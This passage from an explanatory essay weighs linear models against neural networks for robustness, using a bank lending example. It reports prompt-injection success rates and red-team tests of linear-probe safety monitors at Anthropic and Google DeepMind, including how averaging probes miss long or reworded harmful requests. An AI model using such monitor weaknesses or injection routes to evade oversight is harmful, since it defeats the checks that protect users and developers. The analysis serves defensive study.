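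Many capable models can also read much longer inputs, which gives an attacker more input to manipulate, just as extra features did with linear models. Howe and colleagues cite work on attacks that fill a long input with examples of bad behaviour. These attacks succeeded more often with longer inputs, and often worked better on larger models. It isn't clear whether the longer inputs alone explain this or whether models built for long inputs are also more susceptible. Either way, the bank can cap the length of an applicant's documents.

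Tools give attackers another way to reach a model. In the 2025 competition, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The difference was greatest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action.

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
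| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

The two routes weren't always tested in the same scenarios, so the table may overstate the difference. But an agent that never reads material from outsiders can't receive an indirect injection. Whether an agent reads such material depends on how the bank sets it up, and the bank could connect a small model to the same mailbox as a large one.

Small models that run on people's devices face other risks. A Synopsys manager told Semiconductor Engineering that such models mostly lack the professional IT management that protects servers. This is plausible, though Synopsys has an interest in saying it because it sells security technology for chips. As with compressed models on phones, the device's owner may also be able to extract the parameters and use them for a gradient-based attack. Larger models had the clearest advantage against this kind of attack.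 Encrypting the parameters makes extraction harder but adds cost and uses more power.

### Susceptibility and damage

An attack success rate measures how susceptible a model is to attack, but not what the attacker gains. Manadhata and colleagues made a similar distinction for conventional software when they weighted each point of attack by the damage an attacker could do with it.

Suppose the bank is choosing between two systems for handling applications. In the first, a small model gives in to 20% of attacks, but it can only fill in a form, and a false entry costs the bank £1,000 on average. In the second, a large model gives in to 2% of attacks, but it can also approve loans and send money, and a successful attack costs £50,000. The expected loss per attempt is

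- small model: 0.20 × £1,000 = £200
- large model: 0.02 × £50,000 = £1,000

The large model is ten times harder to fool, but the bank's expected loss is five times as high with it because it can send money, while the small model can only fill in the form. Limiting the large model to filling in the form would cut its expected loss to £20, and letting the small model send money would raise its expected loss to £10,000.

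Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. To follow this principle, the bank could use a language model only to copy the ten facts from an applicant's documents, and leave the decision to the logistic regression. An instruction hidden in a bank statement could still falsify those facts, which a dishonest applicant can already do, but it couldn't make the model send money or look up another customer's records.

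## What capability a simpler model gives up

Using an 11-parameter logistic regression for the loan decision makes sense only if it predicts defaults well enough. Each approved applicant who later defaults costs the bank money, whether or not they tried to fool the model. Linear models often predict nearly as well as more complex ones on tables of well-chosen features, but they do far worse on images, audio and free text unless a neural network has processed the input first.

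### Credit and medical scores

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), linear models are the only approach that could claim to be the industry standard for credit risk. Lenders sometimes lose little predictive accuracy by using them. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8902 and XGBoost 0.8940, which means XGBoost correctly ranked about four more pairs of defaulting and non-defaulting borrowers per thousand. A logistic regression with features built from each borrower's daily behaviour reached 0.8996, significantly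 better than the ordinary version and not significantly different from XGBoost. Building the same features from month-end figures removed most of the gain.

Linear models do less well on some other credit data. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit datasets, includes a test that scores applicants with models trained only on loans with known outcomes. On a German dataset, logistic regression scored 0.737 and boosted trees 0.730. On Give Me Some Credit, which records ten facts about each borrower, logistic regression scored 0.697 and the trees 0.800, so the linear model ranked about 50% more pairs in the wrong order. Both models used the same facts, so the trees must have captured curved relationships or combinations of facts that a weighted sum misses. A bank could probably close some of this gap by dividing each fact into bands with separate weights.

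The amount of data also affects which model performs better. In *PaMIR*, logistic regression performed slightly better on average with fewer than 300 known outcomes, but the trees overtook it as the number grew.

Medical risk scores vary in the same way.

| What the model predicts | AUC of logistic regression | AUC of a more complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff arteries | 0.931 | 0.938 (XGBoost) |
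| Recovery after surgery for bleeding around the brain | 0.881 | 0.885 (XGBoost) |
| Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 (TabPFN) |

The artery figures come from *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness*, which chose logistic regression because it was easier to interpret and not significantly worse. A single decision tree, which is also easy to read, scored only 0.810.

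The surgery study, *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, had only 78 patients. It reports that it could reliably detect only AUC differences of about 0.031 or more, twice the whole spread among its models, so the near-tie doesn't show that the models are equally good. The Parkinson's result, from *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, also rests on a small sample. TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training.

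In larger tests, tree-based models do better than both logistic regression and neural networks. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN, a neural network, with twelve conventional models on twelve medical tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients each. The best conventional model was always a random forest or a set of boosted trees, never logistic regression. TabPFN scored lower than that model on ten of the twelve tasks, mostly by less than 0.02, and typically took more than five times as long to run.

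*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on a wide range of tables using Elo ratings, as in chess. The best linear entry had a rating of 919 and the leader, a combination of tuned neural networks, had 1,569. These ratings imply that the leader would win about 98% of comparisons between the two. Elo ratings don't measure the size of each win, but the best method for each dataset also had, on average, an error about 31% lower than the linear entry's. Linear models were still near the bottom of a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), where the best of them won 29% of its comparisons.

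### Pictures, speech and language

A photograph is also a table of numbers, but what it shows depends on how the pixels relate to one another. Take two neighbouring pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and a classifier that has to say whether there is an edge between them. There is an edge if the pixels differ. For a linear classifier to recognise both kinds of edge, it needs

w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

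and to reject two black pixels it needs b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the classifier also reports an edge between two white pixels. If the four combinations are equally common, every linear classifier is wrong at least 25% of the time. Two hidden units are enough to get all four right, because

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

is 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match.

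Recognising a dog takes a great many such comparisons, and they have to work wherever the dog is in the picture. Speech recognition has the same problem with timing, because a word spoken a tenth of a second later arrives at different inputs, to which a linear model gives different weights.

The meaning of a word depends on the words used with it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of statements that differ only in the words that make one of them false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner has "United States Marine Corps" instead, which is the correct answer for someone else. Word counts give a linear model almost no information about which statements are true, because each name appears in one true and one false statement, and the answers also appear in both kinds. Its AUC should be close to 0.5.

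Wu and Wei's classifiers take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One classifier takes a weighted sum of these numbers at every word fragment, smooths the results and keeps the highest. Its AUC rose from 0.82 with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to 0.944 with a 72-billion-parameter one. In this family of models, doubling the language model's size typically cut the classifier's error by 14%. Classifying statements is also much easier than writing text, which a linear model is hardly suited to do.

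### Ordinary mistakes as openings

If a detector already misses an intruder's traffic, the intruder doesn't need an adversarial example to evade it. The NCSC warns that a poorly chosen model may perform badly and be open to exploitation as a result.

elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion detectors show how large such an opening can be. Before any attack on the model, their network with one hidden layer missed 535 in 10,000 malicious connections when it used 12 features, but only 9 when it used 30. With 12 features, even five hidden layers left 418 misses. Removing features therefore did far more harm than removing layers.

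Over 20 independent attempts, an intruder would have a 67% chance of getting past the 12-feature detector at least once, compared with 2% for the 30-feature one. In practice, a detector that misses one kind of intrusion will probably miss it again, so an intruder who finds a gap can keep using it.

### A break-even point

The numbers in this example are invented. A linear model is wrong on 8% of normal inputs and 30% of attacked ones. A neural network is wrong on 2% of normal inputs and 90% of attacked ones. If attackers have altered a share a of all inputs, the overall error rates are

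- linear model: 0.08(1 − a) + 0.30a = 0.08 + 0.22a
- network: 0.02(1 − a) + 0.90a = 0.02 + 0.88a

They are equal when 0.06 = 0.66a, so a = 1/11, or about 9%.

| Share of inputs attacked | Linear model's errors | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 9.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 19.6% |

The network is the better choice below 9%, but only if all errors cost the same. Suppose an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on a normal input. The linear model's extra cost on normal inputs, 0.06(1 − a), then equals the network's extra cost on attacked ones, 0.60ka, when

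a = 1 / (1 + 10k)

If a successful fraud costs the bank ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, k is 10 and the linear model is cheaper once attackers alter about 1% of inputs. For a spam filter, k might be 0.1, since losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting one advert through. The network is then the better choice until half of all messages are attacks.

Developers do make choices like this. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that flag requests for help with hacking. They gave a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless questions about security. The weights partly reflect how rare attacks are. If errors on normal inputs count as false alarms and errors on attacked inputs as misses, the weights of 50 and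 5 happen to make the two invented models exactly equal:

- linear model: 50 × 8 + 5 × 30 = 550
- network: 50 × 2 + 5 × 90 = 550

The share of attacked inputs isn't fixed, because attackers respond to what works. A bank that sees attacks on 5% of applications would choose the network, which has an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 9.1% for the simpler model. If fraudsters then learn that nine in ten attempts succeed against the network, the share could rise past 9%, and the simpler model would make fewer errors. The bank may also have better options than either model, such as an adversarially trained network.

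### Complexity underneath a linear model

A linear classifier that reads a neural network's output depends on that network, which can be far larger. The simpler of Wu and Wei's two classifiers has 3,584 weights when it reads a language model with 7 billion parameters, about two million times as many.

When a linear model takes its features from a neural network, the formula for the smallest change that flips its decision still holds. But the formula measures changes to the features, while an attacker changes the network's input. If a shift of 0.5 in the features would flip the decision, and the network can magnify a small input change up to 50 times, an input change of 0.01 may be enough. To guarantee that a larger change is needed, the owner has to prove something about the network, which is the difficulty a linear model was supposed to avoid.

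Such a classifier is also exposed to attacks developed for the network. The NCSC warns that a system built on a ready-made model can be vulnerable to attacks designed for that model. If a company announces which open-source model it started from, attackers can practise on a copy or on another model derived from it. The NCSC doesn't measure how often this works, but its warning is consistent with the experiments on how attacks transfer between similar models.

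The classifier also works only with the network it was trained on, because its weights refer to that network's internal numbers. Whenever the network changes, the owner has to train a new classifier with labelled examples.

### Simple rules around a complex model

A system can also combine simple and complex parts. The NCSC describes placing controls outside the model, including decision trees and explicit if-then rules. The bank could let a neural network decide on loans of up to £5,000 and send larger ones to a member of staff. An applicant who fooled the network could then take at most £5,000 per loan. The bank would need a second rule against repeated applications, and honest customers who wanted larger loans would have to wait. A limit based on stated income would do little against someone who lies about it.

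The bank could also limit how far the network departs from the logistic regression. Suppose it adds a correction from the network to the regression's score, but limits that correction to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the regression's weights add up to 3 and an attacker can change each fact by at most 0.1, the attacker can move the regression's score by at most 0.3 and the correction by at most 0.4. An applicant refused with a score above 0.7 therefore can't get approved through such changes, whatever the network's output. Widening the range to ±1 would let the network fix more of the regression's mistakes, but the guarantee would then cover only scores above 2.3.

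### Linear classifiers that flag misuse

AI companies use linear classifiers to watch for misuse of language models. A classifier that reads a language model's activations is called a probe, and it adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier takes about 8 billion.

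*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that used separate language models to check users' requests and Claude's answers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the new system, from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines both scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

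Anthropic tested a linear probe as the first stage of a filter for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If the probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have flagged about 110 times as many. A linear model is good enough for the first stage because its false alarms lead only to a second check.

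The researchers also paid people to attack several versions of the system. They counted a serious failure when a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows computing use relative to the older design.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Real queries refused |
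|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. The result in the last row is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the true failure rate had been the same as in the row above, the attackers would have found at most one failure about half the time. Refusals were slightly higher with the probe than with the two designs above it.

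The researchers also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost matching the result for the Haiku classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they worked better together.

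Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind had much worse results when they used the simplest linear probe to detect hacking requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, very long ones | Missed short attacks | Missed very long attacks | Missed reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
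| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Small nonlinear probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging fails on long requests because the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. The long ordinary requests were, on average, more than 900,000 word fragments long. If 100 fragments of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 others score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for entirely harmless text. Using the highest running average makes the harmful passage stand out, but a long harmless text then has hundreds of thousands of chances to set off a false alarm.

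The nonlinear probe avoided both problems by adding a small neural network, and it still cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as the classifier. Anthropic's linear probe may have done better than Google's partly because it read every layer of the model instead of one, an approach Kramár and colleagues didn't try. The two companies also tested different kinds of misuse, so their miss rates aren't directly comparable.

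Google DeepMind's researchers also found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower weighted error than using Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses to protect Gemini, but they caution that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.
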